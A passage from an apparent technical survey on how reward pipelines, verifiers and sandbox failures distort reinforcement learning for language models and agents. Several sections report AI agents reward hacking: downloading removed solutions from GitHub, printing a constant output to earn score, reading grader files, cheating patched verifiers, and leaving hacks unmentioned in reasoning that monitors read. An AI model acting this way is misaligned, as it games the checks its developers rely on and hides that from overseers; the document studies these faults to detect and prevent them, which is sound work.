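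A partial failure does more harm. Suppose four of eight responses are empty and the other four include two correct answers. If the software dropped the empty responses, GRPO would give the correct answers an advantage of +0.87 and the wrong ones −0.87. If it scores them as zero, the correct answers get +1.62 and the wrong ones −0.54. The empty responses also get −0.54, but they contain no text for the update to make less likely. The advantages of the four real responses therefore average +0.54 instead of cancelling, which causes the same drift described earlier for numerical mismatch. The average reward also halves, from 0.5 to 0.25. The drop is easy to see if the fault starts at step 200, but if the fault was there from the first step, the reward curve looks like that of a model training on a hard dataset.

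Masters and colleagues also cite a report from verl's public issue list that the sampler and trainer split the same text into tokens differently. Several users independently reproduced the mismatch. The sampler produces a sequence of token numbers. Agent software often converts these to text to find tool calls and add the tools' replies, and the trainer then converts the text back into tokens. The new sequence may differ from the original because the same text can usually be split in several ways.

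Suppose the sampler wrote "restart" as "re" and "start", and the trainer's tokeniser splits it into "rest" and "art". The sampler gave "re" a probability of 0.3, while the trainer gives "rest" a probability of 0.001 at that point. The gap in log-probability is

log 0.001 − log 0.3 = −5.7

whereas the largest rounding gaps in the experiments with the small Qwen model came close to 1. If the response was correct, the trainer now raises the probability of "rest", a token the policy didn't choose.

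The wrong token's effect also depends on where the old probability comes from. If the trainer recomputes it, the ratio at the first update is exactly 1, and the wrong token affects the update at full strength. If the trainer uses the sampler's value, the ratio is about 0.003 and the token has almost no effect. This protection works only because both versions of the word happen to have two tokens. If one had three, every later probability would be paired with the wrong token unless the software detected the difference in length.

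The reward curve doesn't show this fault directly. The verifier scores the text, which is the same however it is split into tokens, so the rewards are right and only the update is wrong. The fault is also likely to occur in long agent runs. If one token in a thousand changes when the text is tokenized again, 99.3% of 5,000-token rollouts contain at least one changed token. Developers can prevent this by passing the sampler's original token IDs to the trainer. They can also detect it with little compute by converting stored rollouts to text and back, then counting the differences.

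Masters and colleagues also collected a case in which reward curves diverged between two versions of an inference engine on the same seed. The trainer received readable text and correct rewards, but the two versions may have sampled or logged tokens differently. It is impossible to tell from the curves alone whether the new version was at fault, because two runs on the same version and seed also diverge unless the set-up is fully deterministic.

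Comparing the two engine versions without training takes less compute than repeating the runs. A developer can feed the same stored tokens through both versions with the same weights and compare the probabilities. That would reveal changed arithmetic but not a changed default for top-p, which affects only how the engine picks tokens. To detect a changed default, the developer has to generate new responses to a fixed set of prompts with each version and compare the success rates. With 4,000 responses per version and a success rate of 50%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the test detects large changes but misses subtle ones. Verma devotes a chapter of the handbook to pinning exact software versions.

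### Failures that count as wrong answers

An agent's rollout depends on far more infrastructure than a maths answer does. The agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated system where it can run commands without affecting anything else. The sandbox may fail to start, lose its connection or run out of memory, so the training code needs a rule for what reward to give a rollout that did not end properly.

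Masters and colleagues inspected how 50 popular training and evaluation repositories handle such events. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside its headline score. Eleven silently included catastrophic failures in the score, 31 dropped failures without a visible count, and nine logged them somewhere else. These counts add up to 51 because one repository was counted twice, as different parts of it behaved differently.

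Whether crashes count as failures can change a score considerably. If an agent solves 400 of 1,000 tasks, fails 450 and loses 150 to crashes, its success rate is 40% when crashes count as failures and 47% when they are excluded. Anyone who kept the records can recalculate an evaluation score later, but a policy in training will already have learned from the original scoring.

Suppose the model always solves a certain problem unless its sandbox crashes, which happens with probability 2% in each run. About 15% of groups of eight runs will then include at least one crash. If one run crashes and earns zero, RLOO, the method Raoof and colleagues used for their agents, gives it an advantage of −1 and gives the other seven +1/7 each. Without crashes, all eight rewards would be equal and the group would have no effect on training, so everything the model learns from this problem comes from crashes.

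An outage that takes down all eight sandboxes at once does less damage to the policy than scattered crashes, because every run in the group earns zero and there is no update. Yet if outages hit 2% of groups, the average reward falls from 1.00 to 0.98, just as it does with scattered crashes. The two faults therefore look the same on the reward curve, but a count of crashes per group would immediately show which one occurred.

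Masking a missing reward instead of scoring it as zero can still fail, depending on how the code handles the masked value. If the code marks the reward as "not a number" (NaN) and then takes an ordinary average, the whole group becomes NaN. If it uses a sum that skips missing values, the missing reward can still become zero in a run with only one reward function.

### Timeouts and long solutions

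The OpenThoughts-Agent recipe of Raoof and colleagues treats the two most common failures differently. It masks runs that hit a transient infrastructure error and gives timeouts a reward of zero. Masking is sensible because the agent didn't cause the error. Zero reward is sensible for an agent that used up its time without making progress, but the rule also penalizes some agents that were on the way to a correct solution.

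If 10% of correct runs time out, what the policy learns depends on which ones. In the following example, the agent has a short method and a long one, and only the long one ever exceeds the time limit.

| | Short method | Long method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 80% | 20% |
| Success rate with unlimited time | 60% | 80% |
| Correct runs that time out | 0% | 40% |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.48 |

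With unlimited time, the agent would solve 64% of tasks. Timeouts cause a tenth of these to fail, which leaves an average reward of 0.576. The long method earns less than this average and the short method earns more, so training makes the long method rarer, even though it would solve more tasks with unlimited time. If the policy ends up using only the short method, its average reward rises from 0.576 to 0.60 and the run looks successful on the reward curve, but the share of tasks it could solve with unlimited time falls from 64% to 60%.

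If the timeouts instead affect both methods equally, each loses 10% of its correct runs. The average reward at the start is again 0.576, but the long method earns 0.72 and the short one 0.54. The policy moves towards the long method and ends up able to solve 80% of tasks. Two training runs with the same timeout rate and the same initial reward would therefore finish 20 percentage points apart.

A reward of zero for a timeout can be appropriate. If users will impose the same time limit, the short method is better because it delivers an answer in time more often. The zero is a problem when the limit was chosen to keep the hardware busy, without regard to how people will use the agent. A cap on tokens can cause the same problem, but unlike a time limit, it doesn't depend on how fast the machine runs.

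In the example, the long method loses its advantage once more than 25% of its correct runs time out. Suppose the times of these runs follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 400 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 in log time, and the limit is 600 seconds. About 21% exceed the limit, and the long method earns 0.63, slightly more than the short one. On machines where runs take 25% longer, the median is 500 seconds, 36% of the correct runs exceed the limit, and the long method earns 0.51. The two laboratories would train towards opposite methods with the same code, seed and limit. Such differences in speed are realistic, since Masters and colleagues list a systematic timing gap on SWE-Bench Verified between Docker and Modal, two systems for running sandboxes.

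A slow machine is also an infrastructure problem, but it makes the agent run out of time without raising an infrastructure error, so a rule like OpenThoughts-Agent's scores the run as zero. Masking timeouts as well would avoid penalising correct runs that are slow, but it would also avoid penalising agents that stall, much as masking unfinished responses removes the incentive to finish. Limiting the agent's actions or processor time comes closer to measuring its own behaviour. Logging each run's duration and machine at least makes it possible to see when slow machines affect the results.

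Similarly, the sandbox may kill a correct program that builds a large table because it exceeds the memory limit. If this happens while the agent is working, the agent gets an error message and can try an approach that uses less memory. If it happens only in the final tests, the agent is trained on a reward of zero, the same as for a wrong answer. When several sandboxes share one machine's memory, the outcome can also depend on how much the other agents are using.

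### Checking environments before a run

Tests can also be flaky, meaning they sometimes fail on correct code, for instance because two processes finish in an unexpected order. Small failure rates add up across a suite. If each of 30 tests independently fails a correct program 1% of the time, the program passes all of them only 74% of the time.

Rerunning each failed test once raises this to 99.7%. It also helps some wrong programs, since one that passes a test by luck 30% of the time passes within two tries 51% of the time. Reruns are therefore safest for failures that the software can trace to the environment, such as a lost connection.

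Many of these faults can be found without running a policy. A reference solution should pass every time. Ten runs of it have an 89% chance of exposing an environment that fails one time in five, but only a 40% chance if it fails one time in 20. An agent that does nothing should earn zero. If it earns a reward, the task's tests passed before any work was done, which is a different defect from the gaps in test coverage discussed earlier.

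For 1,000 environments this takes 10,000 runs. A training run of 500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, executes the tests 256,000 times, so the check would add about 4% to the testing, and the results could be reused in later training runs. The check should run under the same load as training, because an environment that works on an idle machine may time out when hundreds of others run beside it. It can't find tests that accept the reference solution but reject other correct ones, because it tries only the reference solution.

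When an environment fails the check, developers can repair it or drop it. Dropping it is quicker but changes the mix of tasks. If slow environments fail most often, the training set will contain fewer long tasks, and the policy will train less on the solutions that a timeout would have penalised.

Hacks found during training can also reveal weak environments. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from Google's report in which the company explains that it uses alerts from its monitors to harden environments but avoids using the monitors' output as a training signal. The difference matters for the kind of silence seen in Google's small run. Penalizing the reasoning gives a hack less reward if the model announces it than if it stays silent, while repairing the environment removes the reward in both cases.

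Repairs can miss environments where the model never mentions its hacks, but one mentioned hack per environment is enough. If the model fails to mention 36.4% of its hacks and hacks an environment eight times, the chance that it mentions none of them is about 0.03%, assuming that whether it mentions one hack is independent of whether it mentions the others. That assumption would fail if the model had learned not to mention a particular hack, and monitors that examine the agent's actions would then have to find that hack.

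During training, the reward curve should be read alongside other measurements. Verma describes a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's handbook also pairs common symptoms with a first thing to check. If the reward is stuck at zero, Verma recommends looking at the variation within groups, the code that extracts answers and the format reward before changing the algorithm. If outputs change after the sampler is sped up, Verma recommends measuring the divergence from rollouts at the original precision.

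## Is the reward pipeline part of the trained system?

The *Avalon-M1* team merged 305 fixes into the code of its training environments during one training run. The team had audited the environments beforehand but found many faults only when agents exploited them. It treated the environments as "part of the system under test". Many of the fixes changed which behaviour earned a reward, so no single version of the reward code describes what the model learned from.

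The general claim is that researchers should specify, version, test and report a policy together with the code that rewarded it. Training with version v of the reward pipeline tries to maximise

U_v(θ) = E[ R_v(x, y) ]

where x is a prompt, y is a response from the policy with weights θ, and R_v is the reward. A new learning rate changes the route towards a high U_v, while a new verifier changes U_v itself. The exceptions are changes that leave every reward the same, or that only shift and rescale all rewards in a way that GRPO's normalisation cancels.

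The gap in average reward between two versions of the pipeline also depends on the policy. Suppose the versions disagree only about responses containing a certain phrase, which appears in 0.1% of responses before training. The gap is then at most 0.001, and a test on the untrained policy would find the versions equivalent. If one version rewards the phrase and training makes the phrase appear in 90% of responses, the gap can grow to 0.9.

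The claim that the reward pipeline is part of the trained system has a weak, a moderate and a strong version. The weak version is only that researchers should report the pipeline. The moderate version adds that they should test it as they would test a model, before and during training. Under the strong version, a result is about the policy and pipeline together, so a gain from training with GRPO isn't yet a finding about GRPO itself.

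Older reinforcement learning had less need to version the reward separately. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the environment version in its list of what a reproducible experiment should record. If a simulator computes its own score, that version also determines the reward. In RLVR, the score often comes from a separate answer-matching library with its own settings. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) therefore treats the reward as data, and adds that versioning matters even more when the verifier is learning alongside the policy.

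### Objections and replies

Several of the choices that Khatri and colleagues compared in ScaleRL hardly changed a run's ceiling, which is a reason to doubt that so much detail matters. One was advantage normalisation, which is part of the reward pipeline, so this result counts against the strong form. But none of the six algorithmic choices they compared involved a different verifier. They also learned which details mattered only by varying them one at a time, and other teams can repeat such comparisons only if papers report the details.

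Some verifier errors are also harmless. Zhang found that weak code tests lost only 0.20 points, and Xin found that maths verifiers rarely disagreed about the sign of an advantage on real responses. These results make the strong form implausible as a general rule, since a finding about short maths answers will probably survive a switch to another sound verifier. In both cases, though, the researchers had to measure the errors to learn that they were harmless. Egashira and colleagues' verifier, which rewarded "python", led to a collapse under an algorithm that otherwise worked well. For judge models and agent environments, it seems safer to treat a result as belonging to the pair until someone repeats it with a second verifier.

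Cost is a more serious objection. The computing is often cheap, but the labour is more expensive. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, spent $14.36 on model calls to check 49 programming tasks for incorrect patches that pass the tests. Rajan also reports that the maintainers of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes for each faulty task. At that rate, doing the same for a training set of 10,000 similar tasks would take around three person-years.

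Companies may also not want to publish environments they paid to build, and published tests can end up in the training data of later models. Companies can instead publish a hash of the reward code, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code does. Others can then confirm that two runs used the same code, but they can't judge whether it was any good.

Partial releases can leave similar gaps. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* releases its training prompts and the reward specifications for two evaluation benchmarks, but not the code that computes rewards, parses answers and handles failures, which is pending internal approval and licensing. Readers can inspect the criteria in the released specifications but can't find out what reward a response received if its check crashed.

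### Testing before training

No single practice covers every fault, and few researchers have measured whether these practices improve the trained model.

| Practice | What it can catch | What it misses | Measured effect on a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing the verifier | Parsing and matching bugs | Errors nobody thought to generate | None |
| Attacking and repairing the verifier | Exploitable false positives | Exploits the attacker can't find | Fewer collapses, for one policy and judge |
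| Replaying the untrained policy's responses | Wrong rejections, broken environments | Errors on responses that appear only later | None |
| Error rates at the start and end | Errors that grow during training | Errors in the trusted labels | None, unless someone acts on them |
| Oracle reward | Reward that rises while true performance stalls | Flaws that the oracle shares | None, unless someone acts on it |
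| Run manifest | Undeclared differences between runs | Bugs common to both runs | None |
| Preserved rollouts | Scoring differences, hidden failures | What the policy would have learned from other rewards | None |

Fuzzing means feeding a program many odd inputs to find those it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers for maths answers, tool calls and short programs. For tasks with known answers, a script generates faulty responses of known types, such as a response with two contradictory final answers, or a program that prints the expected output without computing it. The verifier intended for training and a stricter reference verifier then check each response. The script saves every verdict, and the developer inspects the responses that the training verifier accepted but the reference verifier rejected.

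One test used 100 maths responses, 60 of them wrong by Ray's standard. The Math-Verify library accepted ten of the wrong ones. All ten mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the rule the designer wants. A stricter checker accepted none of the wrong responses. Ray presents this as a trade-off because the stricter checker could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. But both accepted all 40 correct responses, so the strictness had no downside in this test.

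A third checker rejected all 80 faulty tool calls it received, but it couldn't parse any of them, so the perfect rejection rate doesn't show that it can detect faults. A fuzzing result should therefore include the share of responses that the verifier could parse.

Ray trained a simple learner, not a language model, to choose among fixed response templates. With a deliberately buggy maths verifier, it reached an average reward of 0.97, although only 17% of its responses met the strict standard. A language model might never write the responses that the verifier wrongly rewards, so the exposure audit of Lyu and colleagues also measures how often the policy produces each pattern.

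Testing an agent environment requires an attacker that can act in it. Rajan had language models write patches that passed the tests, then compared each patch's behaviour with that of the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix in 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 57.8%. A patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong, but the gap between the two models shows that such a rate means little unless the researcher names the attacker. Repairing the tests can also introduce errors. When a model wrote new tests to block the bad patches, the reference fix failed 61.9% of them.

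Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first move the verifier into a separate sandbox that the agent can't modify. A single language model then alternates between looking for exploits and making repairs that block them. To guard against bad repairs, the software accepts a repair only if a reviewer approves it, known good solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can still solve the task.

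On 102 command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5's success rate at cheating fell from 69.9% to 12.1%, while its honest success rate barely changed (from 93.1% to 91.2%). But when Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, it still cheated successfully in 63.1% of attempts.

Neither study trained a policy on the repaired tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a more direct experiment, in which researchers searched for short texts that a judge wrongly accepted and then retrained the judge to reject them. Averaged over ten seeds, false positives during reinforcement learning fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. This is good evidence for testing before training, though the experiment involved only one policy and one judge. A new search also found texts that the retrained judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

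False negatives need a different test. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) recommends running the untrained model's responses through the verifier and looking for legitimate actions that it rejects. In that project, the rules marked 71 successful training attempts as violations. In 26 of these, all from four tasks, the rules had rejected a legitimate action. A similar check finds broken environments. For *Train What You Deploy* (2026), which describes the training of a coding agent, researchers ran each task's own test of its starting state, and 5.9% of the tasks in one collection failed. The training software removes such failures instead of giving the policy a reward of zero.

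### Testing during training

A verifier that works well on the untrained policy's responses may fail later in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They recommend measuring the verifier's false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. This requires labelling a sample with a trusted method, such as human review or hidden tests, and comparing the labels with the verifier's results. If the verifier rejects all of 300 wrong responses, its false positive rate is probably below 1%. But once the policy is right 80% of the time, finding 300 wrong responses means labelling about 1,500, so the rate becomes harder to measure as the policy improves.

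Developers can track the same problem continuously by plotting an oracle reward beside the training reward. But if they use the oracle score to choose checkpoints or settings, they are indirectly optimising for it. An oracle can also share the training judge's weaknesses. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the trusted judge.

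The *Avalon-M1* team audited its rollouts every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. The audits looked for:

- impossible results, such as two final scores in one session
- sessions lost to crashes
- suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files
- clusters of identical scores, and the behaviour behind the highest ones.

Counting identical scores takes little effort, and it exposed a serious flaw in an environment where agents had to write a WebAssembly interpreter. There, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly the same score. A program could earn that score, which was 75% of the best honest result, by printing "error" for every input. For such cases, the team redesigned the scoring so that any constant answer earns about zero.

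After other repairs, agents found new ways to earn reward without solving the tasks. When the team removed solutions from the version history of one set of programming tasks, agents downloaded them from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest, and accounted for about 87% of the total score. The team didn't train a comparison model without the repairs, so it is unclear how much the repairs changed the final policy.

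### A manifest for one run

A run manifest is a file that records the settings and code versions behind a result. In Verma's version, each field guards against a failure she or he had met or catalogued. One field records how the loss is averaged, for instance, and another records the evaluation script. But no field covers the reward code or the verifier version, so two runs with different verifiers could have identical manifests.

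The following manifest, for an invented maths run, fills that gap.

```
run              500 steps, 64 prompts x 8 responses
start model      revision 3f9c
data             4,812 problems, file hash 77ab, seed 1
sampler          version 0.11, temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0
length cap       14,000 tokens; reward 0 if reached
trainer          version 2.4, loss averaged over tokens, no KL
reward code      steps 0-219: commit 5d20
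                 steps 220-499: commit 81be
extraction       last LaTeX box; no box counts as wrong
verifier         matcher 1.3, exact values, 5-second limit
no verdict       drop response before computing group mean
normalisation    prompt mean, batch standard deviation
false positives  step 0: 1 of 300     step 499: 9 of 300
false negatives  step 0: 21 of 300    step 499: 6 of 300
oracle           human review, 200 responses every 50 steps
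failures         1,204 of 256,000 responses had no verdict
rollouts         token IDs, probabilities, rewards, errors
```

Suppose the average reward rises by 5 percentage points at step 220, when the reward code changes. Anyone with the stored rollouts can score the 512 responses from step 219 with both versions of the code. If the old version accepts 230 and the new one accepts 251, the code change accounts for about 4 of the 5 points.

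A manifest should list false positives and false negatives separately because a combined score can hide a rise in one of them. Here the false positive rate grew from 0.3% to 3%, even though J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates, improved from 0.93 to 0.95. Chance alone would produce such a difference in false positives only about one time in 50. If accuracy rose from 40% to 80% over the run, wrong answers received 0.5% of the rewards at the start and 0.8% at the end. That share is small, but if the nine accepted wrong answers follow a common pattern, the policy may be starting to exploit it.

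The verifier's settings need their own line because readers can't infer much about its verdicts from its name. In Xin's audit, the two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed far more often than two verifiers with entirely different code, which disagreed on only 0.4% of the equivalent answers that both could judge.

No controlled study has tested whether manifests help, but missing records can make it harder to find the cause of a problem. Verma used a small draft model to speed up text generation, and the main model accepted 28% of its suggestions. In a later run with a newer version of the inference engine, acceptance fell to 0.05%. Verma had lost some of the original launch settings and so couldn't establish whether the new version was the cause.

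Small projects can keep complete records. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study whose full run cost $5.44, archived its environment, code, settings, logs and all 8,124 scored test responses. It discarded the trained models because anyone can train them again in about 5.5 GPU-hours, but the new models won't be identical to the originals unless the set-up is fully deterministic.

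### Rollout records and the reporting protocol

Masters and colleagues propose a standard called rollout cards for publishing what happened in each run of an agent. A card contains the task, the agent's actions, the environment's outputs, timing, errors and the rule that produced the score. It also lists what the score leaves out, and developers can withhold private material if they declare the omission. Storing the token IDs and probabilities for the 256,000 responses in the invented run would take only about 20 GB if responses averaged 10,000 tokens.

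Later researchers can use saved records to answer questions that the original researchers didn't ask. Masters and colleagues examined 4,855 responses that an earlier benchmark had labeled safe based on their text, and found that the agent had made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 of them.

They also scored existing outputs under different rules. The choice of grader changed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a test of tool use, but moved scores by at most 1 point on two simpler benchmarks. The largest change, 20.9 points, came from using a different standard of success in a set of data-science competitions, counting only gold medals instead of every above-median result. These comparisons all concern evaluation. Rescoring old training rollouts would show where two verifiers disagree, but a policy trained with the other verifier would have gone on to write different responses.

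Gupta and Joshi combine several of these practices in a reporting protocol. They ask researchers to report the verifier's version, answer extraction settings, error rates and share of responses with a verdict, along with an oracle reward. They also ask researchers to report the grader used for final tests separately, repeat runs or give their variance, include random and format rewards as controls, test more than one model family, and release the verdicts and code.

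The protocol would reveal many of the undeclared differences in this field, but it doesn't cover how advantages were normalised or what reward was assigned when a sandbox crashed. Its focus reflects the studies it draws on, which rarely trained agents. Nobody has yet tested whether papers that follow it are easier to reproduce.

### What laboratories disclose

Pan read the reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. Six named at least one of 13 widely adopted training methods, and four named one of the seven open frameworks in the study. The report on OpenAI's gpt-oss gave no detail about its methods. Pan looked for algorithms rather than reward code, so these counts show only that reports often omit the algorithm, even though it is more commonly discussed than the reward code.

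Some newer reports describe how developers protect their rewards. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used an agent to search the training environments for exploits, fixed the ones it found, and ran the agent again. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) removes leaked solutions, blocks suspicious access while the agent works, and excludes confirmed cheating from training. Excluding a cheating response has a different effect from giving it a reward of zero. In a group of eight responses with two correct answers, a reward of zero gives the cheating response an advantage of about −0.6 and makes it less likely, while exclusion does not directly penalize it. Two laboratories that both report filtering out cheating could therefore be training towards different objectives.

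A description of safeguards doesn't show how well they work. *Avalon-M1* reports that the solution was still present in 519 of 2,698 tasks it used from a public coding set, also called MiMo. It is unclear whether MiMo-V2.6 was trained on those tasks with the solutions still present. An outside team could find the fault only because the tasks were public.

In the disclosures about closed models described earlier, Google and Anthropic reported particular faults and their size, but did not let outsiders run the reward code. An evaluator who has only the finished model can test whether it cheats, but can't establish which responses were rewarded during training. Redwood Research had to estimate from outside how hard Anthropic's errors would have been to catch.

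A laboratory could give evaluators more access, without showing them the code, by letting them submit responses and see the rewards. That would be enough for fuzzing and for Redwood Research's test of whether changing the hidden reasoning changes the reward. Evaluators would probably still miss some flaws, since Opus 5 cheated far more successfully when it could read the verifier's code.
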